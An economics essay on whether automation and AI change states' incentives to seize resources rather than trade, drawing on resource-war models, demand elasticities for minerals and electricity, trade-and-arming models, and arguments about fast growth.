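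AI could make weapons precise enough to disable a mine's guards without damaging the mine. But a defender that expects to lose can destroy the equipment, and automation may make this easier, because a single command could erase the software that runs the site. Sabotaging a mine only delays the income from its ore, but a data center's chips lose value quickly, so a long delay there is nearly as bad for the attacker as destruction.

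War also destroys lives, and the fear of losing them deters violence. *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) models how deadlier weapons affect this deterrence. In the model, they mainly deter conflict where people can earn high returns by investing in their livelihoods, but increase violence where returns are low, because they make the future less worth investing in. The theory is about people whose own lives are at risk. A government that attacks with machines risks fewer of its citizens' lives, so this deterrent could weaken even in a prosperous society.

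### Nuclear retaliation

For some targets, the possible losses are so large that little else affects the decision to attack. Suppose the attacker's own economy earns 1,000 a year, and conquest would add the 12.5 from the illustration. A 1.25% chance that retaliation permanently destroys that economy would cancel the entire gain. Weisiger argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that a single successful strike could do intolerable damage. A rational government would therefore hardly ever try to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, even if it had AGI.

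AI might eventually make missile submarines and mobile launchers easier to track. But finding most of them wouldn't be enough for an attacker, since the few that survived could still destroy several cities. The attacker would need to be nearly certain that its tracking system would find them all, even though it could never fully test that system.

But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Weisiger limits the claim to threats against their core interests. A threat to start a nuclear war over an uninhabited island or an unmanned drilling platform is hard to believe. Some other states have nuclear-armed allies, but an ally may be unwilling to risk its own cities to protect another state's copper.

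### Whether owners can keep seizure unprofitable

An owner can deter seizure without being able to win a war, as long as it makes seizing a worse choice than buying, and a rich owner can afford to do so. In the illustration, the automated territory earns 100 a year and the attacker's profit is 12.5. If each dollar of defense adds a dollar to the attacker's costs, spending 13 makes the invasion unprofitable and leaves the owner with 87. AI also makes guards cheap for the defender, just as it makes soldiers cheap for the attacker. Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions that use advanced AI to become even harder to attack. Together, strong defenses and nuclear deterrence give good reason to doubt that a higher property share would lead to general war among major powers.

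Attackers can choose their targets. A small state may be unable to match each increase in a large neighbor's forces, and each dollar it spends on defense may raise the neighbor's cost of attacking by much less than a dollar. An attacker can also take one remote deposit at a time, each too small to justify a major war.

A captured resource may also be worth more than the income it produces. *Fighting Against the Odds* studies struggles for political power in which the winner gains an advantage in later fights. This raises the stakes, and fighting can become more intense as the sides become more unequal, whereas the usual result is that equal rivals fight hardest. Minerals and sites for generating electricity could have a similar effect if the winner could use them to build more military AI. A state might then accept a loss on the first conquest because it expected the next to be easier.

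The state most exposed to seizure would have valuable minerals in a thinly populated region, weak military AI and no nuclear-armed ally willing to fight for it. A conqueror would get most of its income there from property, few residents would resist, and retaliation would be unlikely.

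## How growing scarcity changes the incentive to fight

The calculations so far treat a deposit's value as fixed. In practice, mining depletes the deposit, and the price of what is left tends to rise. A state that would rather buy ore than invade for it today might prefer to invade once half the ore is gone.

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) models two countries. One owns a stock of a resource that can't be replenished, such as oil. The other has none and buys it. Every year the buyer chooses how much to spend on arms and whether to invade. An invasion gives the buyer a fraction of the remaining stock and destroys the rest, and the more it has armed, the larger its fraction. The buyer can't commit to never attacking, and the seller can't commit to a fair price next year. The wars that motivated the model include the War of the Pacific and Iraq's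 invasion of Kuwait.

### When scarcity makes a stock more valuable

The model's results depend mainly on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. Elasticity is low for gasoline, because people still have to drive to work, and high for a product with a close substitute, such as one brand of bottled water. The table shows what happens when the quantity available each year halves.

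| Elasticity of demand | Price | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times the start | 2 times the start |
| 1 | 2 times the start | unchanged |
| 2 | 1.41 times the start | 0.71 times the start |

If the price elasticity of demand is below one, buyers spend more in total on the resource as it becomes scarcer. This gives an importer a growing reason to seize the stock, because owning it would save that money.

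In symbols, let e be the remaining stock, G the buyer's spending on arms, w(G) the fraction of the stock it would capture, and V the value of owning what it captures. A buyer that plans to attack chooses G to maximize

V(w(G) × e) − G

As in the gas field example, it arms until the last dollar only just pays for itself. With a constant elasticity ε, the value of one more unit varies as e^(−1/ε). One more percentage point of the stock contains a number of units proportional to e. The return to seizing a larger fraction therefore varies as

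e × e^(−1/ε) = e^(1 − 1/ε)

Halving the stock doubles this return at an elasticity of 0.5 and cuts it to about 71% of its original value at an elasticity of 2. More generally, as the stock shrinks, the buyer's best level of arming rises if the elasticity is below one and falls if it is above one (Proposition 1 of the paper).

Suppose the buyer expects to pay 100, in today's money, for all its future imports, and an army able to take the whole stock would cost 150, so buying is cheaper. Once half the stock is gone, the remaining bill is 200 if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and the army has become the cheaper option. If the elasticity is 2, the bill has fallen to 71, and the buyer has less reason to attack than before. Even with elastic demand, the buyer attacks straight away if the stock is so large at the start that the bill exceeds the cost of the army.

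### Private firms as sellers

In the first version of the model, many firms own the stock, each too small to affect the price. Without a threat of war, they sell at a pace that makes the price rise at the rate of interest. This is the Hotelling rule, and it holds because a firm would otherwise gain by selling everything sooner or by waiting.

When demand is inelastic (elasticity below one), each sale makes invasion slightly more attractive by shrinking the stock. No firm takes this into account, since its own sales barely affect the risk. If the firms expect an invasion in ten years, they try to sell everything before then, because they would lose whatever was left. The buyer foresees having nothing to seize, so it attacks earlier, which leads the firms to sell earlier still. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the unraveling of peace. War breaks out immediately if firms can extract as fast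 as they like, but limits on extraction can delay it.

Peace breaks down only if the buyer can capture a large enough share of the stock. In the constant-elasticity case, that threshold is ε^(ε/(1−ε)), or one half when the elasticity is 0.5. At that elasticity, a buyer that expects war to destroy more than half the stock never attacks, because the destruction would leave it short of the resource too. If the buyer can capture more than the threshold share, neither the price of arms nor the suffering of the seller's citizens prevents war. The import bill eventually exceeds any fixed cost of arming, and the firms cannot buy the attacker off.

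Fighting leaves most ore in the ground, so an attacker that could hold a mine might well pass the model's threshold for war. But the model includes only two losses for the attacker, its spending on arms and the part of the stock lost in the fighting. It omits nuclear retaliation, lost trade in other goods and the cost of occupation, any of which could prevent a war.

### A government that controls sales

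In the second version, the seller's government sets both price and quantity. Each year the buyer arms, the government makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the buyer either accepts it or goes to war. Unlike a small firm, the government can take into account how its sales affect the buyer's plans. If demand is inelastic, it sells more slowly than the Hotelling rule implies, which keeps the stock larger and the buyer's arming lower.

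This can prevent a war that would have been inevitable with competing firms. When demand is inelastic, peace is certain if the most the buyer could ever spend on arms in a year is small enough compared with what the seller would lose in a war. For example, suppose both sides value a payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff this year, and war would leave the seller 1,000 worse off than living in peace without selling anything. Peace is then certain if the buyer could never spend more than about 53 a year on arms.

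But the same control can also cause a war. The government offers just enough to make the buyer as well off as it would be after invading. An unarmed buyer would have no credible threat and would get very poor terms, so the buyer arms every year, even in peacetime. With competing firms, a buyer that doesn't intend to attack has no reason to arm. The government ends up paying for the buyer's arms through the lower prices it must offer. When demand is inelastic, this cost grows as the stock shrinks, and the government may eventually prefer war to the discounts needed to avoid it.

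AI could help a government pace its sales, which requires good forecasts of how buyers will respond. Forecasts would not remove a buyer's reason to arm, which is fear that the seller will exploit it once it is weak.

### How strongly buyers respond to prices

Acemoglu and colleagues focus on inelastic demand because of the evidence on oil. They cite short-run elasticities between 0.01 and 0.1, and long-run elasticities that are higher but still below one.

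Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for battery minerals are also below one, but they vary widely. In *Estimating price elasticity of demand for mineral commodities used in lithium-ion batteries*, Shojaeddini, Alonso and Nassar (2024) report 0.11 for lithium, 0.09 for nickel, 0.45 for cobalt and 0.58 for flake graphite. They find that demand for the three metals was less elastic than in earlier years. In *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access*, Irizawa (2026) uses data on mines and refineries from 2015 to 2024 and estimates 0.51 for lithium (margin of error about 0.17 to 0.85).

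According to the formula, halving the stock of lithium would almost double the return to seizing a larger fraction of it if the elasticity is 0.51, but would multiply that return by about 270 if the elasticity is 0.11. The second result is hard to believe, because carmakers could redesign their batteries over the decades it takes to use up half a deposit, so an elasticity that low is unlikely to last. A government weighing a long occupation should care about the long-run elasticity, which is harder to measure.

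Irizawa also simulates a ban on ore exports to China, which refined 72% of the world's lithium in 2024. World lithium output falls by 25% and the price rises by 77%, so buyers pay about 32% more in total for less lithium. Output falls because refineries elsewhere soon reach full capacity and, together with producers that extract lithium from salt water, replace only 41% of China's lost output. A state could help relieve the shortage by building refineries, but not by seizing a lithium mine.

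### Substitutes, recycling and new supply

The prediction of inevitable war holds only if the import bill keeps growing without limit as the stock runs out, and a good enough substitute prevents that. Suppose a country uses 10 units of a mineral a year at a price of 10, the elasticity is 0.5, and a substitute is available at a price of 40. When supply falls to 5 units, the mineral's price reaches 40 and the yearly bill doubles from 100 to 200. Without the substitute, another halving would raise the price to 160 and the bill to 400. With the substitute, the price stays at 40, so the bill for the mineral falls to 100 and the country makes up the difference with 2.5 units of the substitute.

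The incentive to seize the mineral therefore peaks just as the substitute becomes competitive, and then declines. If AI research cut the substitute's cost from 40 to 20, the yearly bill would never exceed about 141. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their main results would need to change if an oil importer could switch to something like nuclear power, but they don't work out how.

Rare earths provide a real-world test of how fast substitution happens. China tightened its export limits in 2010 after a territorial dispute with Japan, and prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) finds a surge of patents outside China for ways to use less of these metals or replace them. Carmakers including Toyota and Tesla announced such efforts. Industries outside China that relied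 heavily on rare earths increased their exports faster than other industries did. In the paper's model, innovation offsets almost all the losses that the limits would otherwise have caused abroad.

New American and Australian projects also helped, cutting China's share of rare earth production from over 90% to about 70% by 2014, according to *Global Industry Will Outmaneuver China's Rare Earth Export Controls*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. But prices stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed its export limits after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. China imposed new limits in April 2025 and still does about 90% of rare earth processing. Substitution made the limits much less damaging but did not end importers' dependence on China. No importer responded with force, but because China has nuclear weapons, this is weak evidence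 of how importers would treat a weaker seller.

AI could shorten those five years. Software can screen thousands of candidate materials for a magnet in the time a chemist takes to test a handful, which would make long-run demand more elastic. Firms would still have to test the magnet in motors and build a factory to make it, so the time saved depends partly on how much robots speed up construction. AI research could also increase demand for a scarce mineral by finding new uses for it.

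Recycling matters because the model treats every unit extracted as gone for good, which is true of burned oil but not of most metals. A country that imports copper builds up its own stock in cables and motors, which it can melt down later without asking the seller. But recycling helps much less when an economy grows very fast. Suppose equipment lasts ten years and recyclers recover all the metal in it. If the economy grows 3% a year, old equipment can supply about 74% of the metal needed for new equipment. If the economy doubles every year, old equipment can supply only about 0.1%, because the equipment wearing out dates from when the economy was about a thousandth of its present size.

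New mines respond to prices too, though slowly. Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues studied mine-level output of eight minerals between 2000 and 2019 and found that a 10% price rise increased production by about 5% over the next five years. If demand grows by 10% and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price rises 21% when supply is fixed, but only 10% when supply responds as they estimate. *Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (2026) notes that cobalt output depends on how much nickel and copper miners produce, so the response may be weaker for cobalt. It is also weaker in Africa, which the Banque de France's *Estimating the price elasticity of critical mineral supply* (2025) attributes to conflicts near mines. Violence can therefore worsen the scarcity that gives states a reason to fight.

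### Electricity and chips

Oil and gas fit the model well, and so does electricity generated from them. Solar and wind power do not, because using today's sunlight or wind leaves just as much for tomorrow. A good solar or wind site can become more valuable as demand grows, but using it does not deplete it.

Demand for electricity is inelastic. A study of Illinois households cited in *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) puts the elasticity at 0.09 in the short run and 0.35 in the long run. Users of computing power may respond even less, because most of them pay the same price all day. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) points out that they therefore have no incentive to cut back when the grid is under strain. Contracts that passed on the changing cost of power would give them that incentive, and AI agents could reschedule work within seconds.

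There is some evidence that electricity supply can keep up with demand from AI. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that residential electricity prices in Virginia, the US state with the most data-center growth, changed by close to the national average. This is only suggestive, since companies prefer to build where power is cheap and plentiful.

It is unclear whether the elasticity of demand for chips is above or below one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate a short-run elasticity just above one for the use of large language models, but they call the estimate preliminary, and it covers AI services rather than hardware. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, on the grounds that electricity and computing costs are small compared with the value of the services.

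How growing scarcity changes the incentive to fight matters less for chips than for oil, because the supply of chips grows over time instead of running down. Depletion therefore gives a chip importer no reason to attack. An embargo might, but the importer would then be fighting for access to a supply that still exists.

### More buyers, armed sellers and growing demand

The basic model has one buyer and a seller that can't defend itself. Acemoglu and colleagues relax both assumptions in extensions, and the role of elasticity stays the same. When the seller can arm and demand is inelastic, both countries arm more heavily as the stock runs down. With several buyers, each also arms against the others. In the paper's worked example, going from two buyers to ten makes each arm 1.8 times as heavily, even if the stock per buyer is unchanged. These extensions assume that war would be an infinite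 loss for the seller, so it always makes an acceptable offer. They can therefore show how arming changes, but not whether extra buyers or a well-defended seller would make war more likely.

The buyer in the model also can't store what it buys. A real importer can fill warehouses and tanks while prices are low, which gives it time to find a substitute if supplies stop. The seller may find it hard to tell why the buyer is stockpiling, since a state planning an invasion would do it too.

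The model's most important omission for AI-driven economies is growth in demand, since it assumes the buyer's need stays the same as the stock shrinks. Lithium demand rose by nearly 30% in 2024, compared with about 10% a year in the 2010s, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025*. If the need doubles and the quantity available each year doesn't change, the price quadruples at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 41% at an elasticity of 2. When demand is elastic, a stock loses value as it runs out, but its value still rises if the economy that needs it is growing quickly.

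## What AI-driven economies gain from trade, and when trade increases arming

A state that invades its copper supplier loses whatever else the two were trading. How much this deters an attack depends on what AI-driven economies would still buy from each other. If every country can run similar AI systems, each might be able to make what it needs at home and import only raw materials.

### Why similar economies would still trade

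A country can gain from trade even if it is better than its partner at making everything. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing her taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. The accountant has a comparative advantage in taxes, meaning she gives up less than the lawyer does by working on them.

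Suppose two automated states each have 100 hours of machine time. State A has rich ore and modern factories, so each hour produces either 6 tonnes of copper or 6 robots. In state B, each hour produces either 1 tonne of copper or 3 robots. To make a robot, A gives up a tonne of copper, while B gives up only a third of a tonne, so B has a comparative advantage in robots.

| | A's copper | A's robots | B's copper | B's robots |
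|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade, each splits its time evenly | 300 | 300 | 50 | 150 |
| A spends 75 hours mining, B only builds robots | 450 | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| A then swaps 100 tonnes for 150 robots | 350 | 300 | 100 | 150 |

Each state ends up with as many robots as before and 50 more tonnes of copper.

Suppose B then installs A's AI and copies its factories, so that it also builds 6 robots an hour, but its ore is still poor. The gain from trade rises from 100 tonnes of ore to 250. Without trade, the two states together produce 350 tonnes and 600 robots. If A only mines and B only builds robots, they produce 600 tonnes and 600 robots. If B's ore were also as good as A's, they would gain nothing by specializing. Similar AI would therefore reduce trade based on differences in skill, such as exports of software and engineering, but it could increase trade based on differences in geology and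 climate.

Even identical countries can gain from trade through economies of scale. If two countries need the same two types of chip and each type costs $10 billion to develop, they spend $40 billion in total by working separately and $20 billion if each develops one type for both. AI might shrink this gain by making the design work cheap. Factories and specialized suppliers are harder to copy than software, so they would keep trade going for longer. But an economy that doubled its equipment every year could probably build its own within several years.

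Differences in resources would last longest. Mature AI economies might therefore trade mostly in ore, electricity and goods that need a lot of either to make, such as aluminum. That is a problem for the prediction of agreement, because these are also the easiest for an attacker to take.

Comparative advantage explains why A does better by trading with B than by isolating itself, but A might do better still by conquering B. In the first version of the example, trade gains A 50 tonnes of copper. If A could capture B's machines and run them as productively as its own, it would gain 600 tonnes, minus the resources it used or lost in the war. Explaining why A would choose trade over war therefore requires a reason beyond comparative advantage.

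### Repeated exchange and the temptation to attack

Salib and Goldstein study conflict between people and AI systems with different goals, and they propose letting those systems make contracts and own property. In their model, each side can attack or leave the other alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, yet both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

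The two sides can then make a series of small exchanges, and each side gains 3 from every exchange. An attack at any point ends the series. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking. If one side expects the other to keep trading, its best choice is to keep trading too.

The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest that discounting future gains would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But discounting also limits the total value of trade, however many exchanges there are. If each exchange counts for a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. Peace is therefore better only for a state that discounts the future by less than about 20% a year if there is one exchange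 a day, or about 3% if there is one a week. A state that expects its partner's exports to become obsolete soon would discount future gains much more heavily.

Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, because a state that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, a state does better by holding back only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other state will hold back too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein argue that large gains from trade make peace more likely, and these figures support their argument if trade is worth much more than a successful attack.

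Most of this reasoning also applies to states. It matters less for firms under working courts, because those firms already have strong reasons not to attack each other. Salib and Goldstein rely on courts to enforce the small exchanges, but they concede that no court could enforce a promise not to attack, since the winner could destroy or capture the court.

States can often manage small exchanges without a court to enforce them. In the model, a buyer who takes delivery and doesn't pay gets 5 instead of 3. If the seller then refuses to deal with it again, the buyer gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating is therefore a bad choice if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. The condition for not attacking is much harder to meet, so a long record of honest trade is only weak evidence that neither side would start a war.

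What the parties trade also matters. Salib and Goldstein point out that trading resources creates no further gains once each resource belongs to whoever values it most. If a state sells its mine outright, it gets one payment, and the buyer then has less to lose if the state collapses. If it instead sells refining or repairs every year, the buyer has a continuing reason to leave it intact.

### Whether a stronger state would replace its partner

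One objection is that a strong enough state could take its partner's resources and do the partner's work itself instead of trading. In debates about advanced AI, people often make this point by saying that humans don't trade with ants.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day such a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, whereas light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. Killing the ants and taking their food would not get that work done. On this account, we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, whereas AI systems and people can communicate, as can states.

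The reply works well when the stronger side can't copy its partner's skills. But Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can do, and AI-driven states could be able to do each other's work sooner than that. A conqueror could then replace its partner, as in the Mexico example, unless it needed the partner's specialized factories and suppliers, a protection that a state exporting mainly copper ore lacks.

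Even a partner with no useful skills can sell its cooperation. Grace notes that we would gain if we could offer ants a plate of honey to leave the house instead of killing them. Similarly, a weak state could lease a mine to a strong one and let its robots in, so the strong state would not have to invade. The rent would depend partly on how much damage the weak state could do by resisting.

Salib and Goldstein note that shared bottlenecks also limit the gains from trade. An AI system that is short of chips can gain by paying people to do other work, because people don't need those chips to live. But if it is short of energy, which people do need, it may prefer to let them starve and use the energy itself. Two automated states would be in this second, more dangerous position, since both run on electricity, chips and copper. War still isn't inevitable, because if one state gets twice as much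 output from a megawatt-hour as the other, there is a price at which both gain from a sale.

### Trade and arming over a disputed resource

Trade can be an alternative to fighting, but it can also change how much rivals spend on weapons while they remain at peace. In *Trade and insecure resources*, Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2015) study two neighboring countries that both claim some land. Each country's labor and part of its land are secure, but arming determines how they divide the rest. The two countries don't trade with each other. They can either stay closed or trade with the rest of the world at prices they are too small to influence.

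The model has two goods, and the land-intensive one takes more land per worker than the other. When the price of the land-intensive good rises, rents rise and wages fall. Weapons then become cheaper relative to the land they can be used to win, so both countries arm more. A fall in the price has the opposite effect.

In *Trade, Insecurity, and the Costs of Conflict* (2022), Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos describe a simpler version in which producing oil takes only land, and producing butter or guns takes only labor. As an invented example, suppose each country has 100 workers, and each worker makes one unit of butter or one gun. A disputed field yields 100 barrels of oil, which the countries divide in proportion to their guns. People spend half their income on oil and half on butter.

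If a barrel sells for p units of butter, the field is worth 100p. Each country makes 25p guns, by the earlier formula for two equal rivals. The last column of the table is an index of living standards, the square root of the product of oil and butter consumed.

| | Guns per country | Oil trade per country | Oil consumed | Butter consumed | Living standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade (domestic oil price 1.33) | 33 | none | 50 | 67 | 57.7 |
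| Trade at a world price of 1 | 25 | imports 12.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Trade at a world price of 2 | 50 | exports 12.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 53.0 |

When oil is cheaper abroad than at home, both countries import it. The disputed field becomes less valuable, so they make fewer guns and gain from both trade and lower military spending. When oil is more expensive abroad, both countries export it, the field becomes more valuable, and they make more guns. At a world price of 2, trade would have raised living standards to 58.9 if the countries had still made 33 guns each, but the extra guns more than cancel this gain. Trade becomes better than isolation again only at a world price above about 5.3.

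The countries may open to trade anyway. If both stay closed, each has living standards of 57.7. If only one trades, at a world price of 2, it gets 58.6, and the closed country falls to 52.1 because its rival arms more heavily. If both trade, each gets 53.0. Each country does better by trading, whatever the other does, so both trade and end up worse off than if both had stayed closed. Garfinkel and colleagues prove that this prisoner's dilemma arises over a range of world prices. At prices only slightly above the domestic one, it is also stable for both countries to stay closed.

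They suggest that the Nile fits the model. Egypt grows cotton, which takes a lot of water, so a higher world price for cotton makes the river's flow more valuable to Egypt. When Ethiopia was planning dams upstream, Egypt threatened to destroy them from the air. Closing both economies to trade would reduce the stakes in such a dispute, but they would lose the gains from trade. An enforceable division of the water would remove the reason to arm while preserving those gains.

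In the resource-war model of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, an importer's growing bill gives it a reason to invade, because it depends on one seller whose stock is running out. Here, the rivals can buy from the rest of the world at a price they don't affect, so cheap imports reduce what they could gain from the disputed field. An importer with many suppliers is closer to the rivals' situation.

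### Trade with enemies and with friends

Large countries do affect world prices, so trade can influence arming in another way. *Arming in the global economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2020) models two rivals that dispute a resource and specialize in different exports. If one wins more of the resource, it produces more of its own export, whose price falls. Its rival produces less, so the winner pays more for the goods it imports from that rival. Both price changes reduce what a country gains from arming. Unless the rivals have very different mixes of resources, both arm less than they would without trade. Even when one arms more, their combined arming falls.

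The effect reverses if the rivals sell the same good to a third country. Taking the resource then cuts a competitor's output, which supports the price of the winner's exports. Two states that use similar AI and sell similar robots to the same customers could be in this position. As AI made their economies more alike, they would have less reason to trade with each other and would compete more for outside buyers. But the model leaves out gains from scale, which could keep similar economies trading.

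Garfinkel and colleagues test these predictions using data on 67 countries from 1986 to 1999. They examine how a country's military spending varies with the cost of trading with its rivals and with the cost of trading with other countries. Rivals are countries that diplomats and governments treated as a military threat. To reduce the risk that military tensions were driving trade costs, they use changes over time in how strongly distance affects trade. Trade costs that are 10% higher with rivals are associated with about 2% more military spending, while trade costs that are 10% higher with other countries are associated with about 2% less.

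Both results match the theory, but the evidence is weak. When the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries, the estimates hardly change but become much less certain. For a 10% rise in trade costs with rivals, the margin of error runs from a tiny fall in military spending to a rise of about 4%. For the same rise in trade costs with friends, it runs from a fall of about 13% to a rise of 9%. Countries with no rivals also tend to spend less on their militaries when trade costs are higher, which the theory doesn't explain. The trade costs come from data on manufactured goods, so we can learn little from them about trade in ore or oil.

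Trade can also increase arming by making countries richer. The 2022 survey describes a model in which two countries trade now and may fight later. Both spend some of their gains on weapons, but the smaller country gains more for its size, so the balance of power shifts toward it. If the countries are very unequal at the start, the larger one can lose more from this shift than it gains from trade. A leading AI state could have the same reason to refuse to sell chips to a smaller rival, even at a good price.

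### When labor is no longer the secure factor

In the 2015 model, labor is the part of the economy that a rival can't capture. Full automation would replace most labor with machines, and the consequences would depend on whether machines are just as safe from capture.

If they are, machines take labor's place in the model. Cheap imports of resource-intensive goods still reduce arming, and exports of them can still increase it. But growth makes the contested resource more valuable, so countries build more guns. Suppose each country in the oil example has ten times as many machines as it had workers, and the world price of oil has risen from 1 to 10. Each country then makes 250 guns instead of 25, which is the same share of a larger economy. If oil is hard to replace and its price rises more than tenfold, arming takes a growing share.

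If a rival can seize machines too, the effect of trade may reverse. Garfinkel and colleagues note that the "land" in their model could stand for physical capital, but they always assume that one factor is secure from seizure. Suppose instead that guns determine each country's share of all the oil and butter that both countries produce.

| What the rivals can seize | Guns without trade | Guns with trade at a price of 1 | Living standards without trade | Living standards with trade at a price of 1 |
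|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil only | 33 | 25 | 57.7 | 62.5 |
| Oil and everything the machines make | 67 | 75 | 40.8 | 37.5 |

The world price is the same in both rows, but trade reduces arming in the first and increases it in the second. In the second row, everything is at stake, and the countries use so many machines to make guns that butter becomes scarce at home. They therefore export oil to pay for butter, whereas in the first row they export butter to pay for oil. Selling oil at the higher world price makes the whole prize more valuable, and both countries end up poorer than they would have been without trade.

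Whether machines are more like workers or land depends largely on whether their owner can permanently disable them before a rival takes over. If the owner can, the machines are worth little to a captor, and most of the economy stays secure. If a captor can install its own software and restart them, it can seize much more than land and ore.

Not every pair of rivals can import resource-intensive goods, because someone has to export them. Two AI-driven powers that buy aluminum cheaply from elsewhere have less reason to fight over a disputed hydropower site. But their purchases raise the price of aluminum, which makes disputed rivers more valuable to neighbors that export it.

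## Whether very fast growth weakens the reasons to fight

Growth makes a disputed oil field more valuable, which gives rivals a reason to arm. Growth also increases what each rival will have if nobody fights. Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the second effect far outweighs the first if growth is large enough. The title refers to Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off.

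Suppose two states each own half of the available resources, which total 1 unit. While the total is fixed, one state can gain only if the other loses. If the total grows by 50%, both can gain, but a state that takes 90% leaves the other with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, a state left with 10% has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

How much a larger share appeals to a state depends on its utility function, which measures how much each outcome is worth to it. Linear utility rises by the same amount with each extra unit of resources, while logarithmic utility, which Drexler uses, rises by the same amount with each doubling. Under logarithmic utility, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The table shows the gains in logarithmic utility from the starting point.

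| Growth in the total | Gain from keeping half | Gain from taking 90% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 0.59 |

With logarithmic utility, taking 90% more adds the same amount to a state's utility whether growth is 50% or thousandfold. That amount more than doubles the state's gain in the first case but increases it by only about 9% in the second, where growth alone already brings a much larger gain. Logarithmic utility alone therefore gives a state no reason to care less about its share in a richer world.

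Drexler acknowledges the problem in a footnote. Most people would care far more about doubling their present wealth than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives, but a logarithmic utility function values both doublings equally. The argument therefore holds only if decision-makers judge the whole expansion from today's position, in what is effectively a single decision. That is plausible for a person choosing once but less so for a government, because later leaders will judge from their own position at the time.

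### What a failed grab would cost

The argument is stronger when it is based on risk. In a 2018 talk, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that trying to take nearly everything has negative expected value because it provokes conflict. He didn't specify in the talk how high the risk must be for this to hold, but we can calculate it.

Let g be the growth in the total, q the chance that the grab fails, and f what the state has if it does. With logarithmic utility, trying to take 90% beats accepting half if

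(1 − q) × ln(0.9g) + q × ln(f) > ln(0.5g)

which rearranges to

q < ln(1.8) ÷ ln(0.9g ÷ f)

If a failed grab leaves the state with its original half, f is 0.5 and the limit is ln(1.8) ÷ ln(1.8g). That is 59% when the total grows by half and 8% when it grows a thousandfold. If failure instead leaves the state with 10% of the enlarged total, f is 0.1g. The g then cancels, so the limit is ln(1.8) ÷ ln(9), or 27%, however much the total grows.

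With linear utility, the condition is (1 − q) × 0.9g + q × f > 0.5g, so the limit on q is 0.4g ÷ (0.9g − f). The last row of the table is for a state that is easier to satisfy and values each doubling half as much as the one before.

| How the state values resources | Limit if failure leaves its original half, 1.5 times growth | Limit if failure leaves its original half, 1,000 times growth | Limit if failure leaves 10% of the enlarged total |
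|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71% | 44% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | 59% | 8% | 27% |
| Each doubling worth half the last | 47% | 0.04% | 10% |

Thousandfold growth strongly discourages a state from seizing resources only if the state values further resources less and less and failure would shut it out of the growth. The second condition is hard to meet, because a state that loses a war may rebuild and go on growing, as Germany and Japan did after 1945. If failure only puts the state one doubling behind, then with logarithmic utility it would accept up to a 46% risk of failure, however much growth is coming. A government that considers only the next doubling would accept the same risk, even if ten doublings were coming.

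War could also destroy much of what the winner hopes to gain. If fighting destroyed more than 44% of the enlarged total, a side certain to win 90% of the remainder would still do better by peacefully keeping half of the original. But most of the enlarged total doesn't exist yet. A war fought early destroys today's factories, and an economy that doubles every year could replace half of them in a year. Fast growth therefore makes peace more rewarding but also speeds recovery from war, unless the war destroys the knowledge and institutions behind the growth.

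### Actors that always want more

Personal consumption fits the logarithmic assumption well, because people benefit less from extra consumption as they get richer. A firm's utility is closer to linear, because its shareholders usually own many other companies, so they want it to maximize expected profit and don't much mind if it takes risks. A government's utility might also be close to linear if it aims to settle as many planets, or support as many followers of its religion, as possible. Such aims are rare in budgets today because more urgent needs come first. Once growth has met those needs, such aims could determine how a state uses whatever is left.

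Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its paper *Moral public goods are a big deal* treats linear preferences as reasonably likely but describes a way for people who have them to cooperate. In its example, each person can spend everything on simulations of themselves, or they can all pay for something that everyone values. Each person values a unit of the shared good a thousandth as much as a unit of the private one, but pooling buys a million times as many units as one person could buy alone, so everyone gets a thousand times more value.

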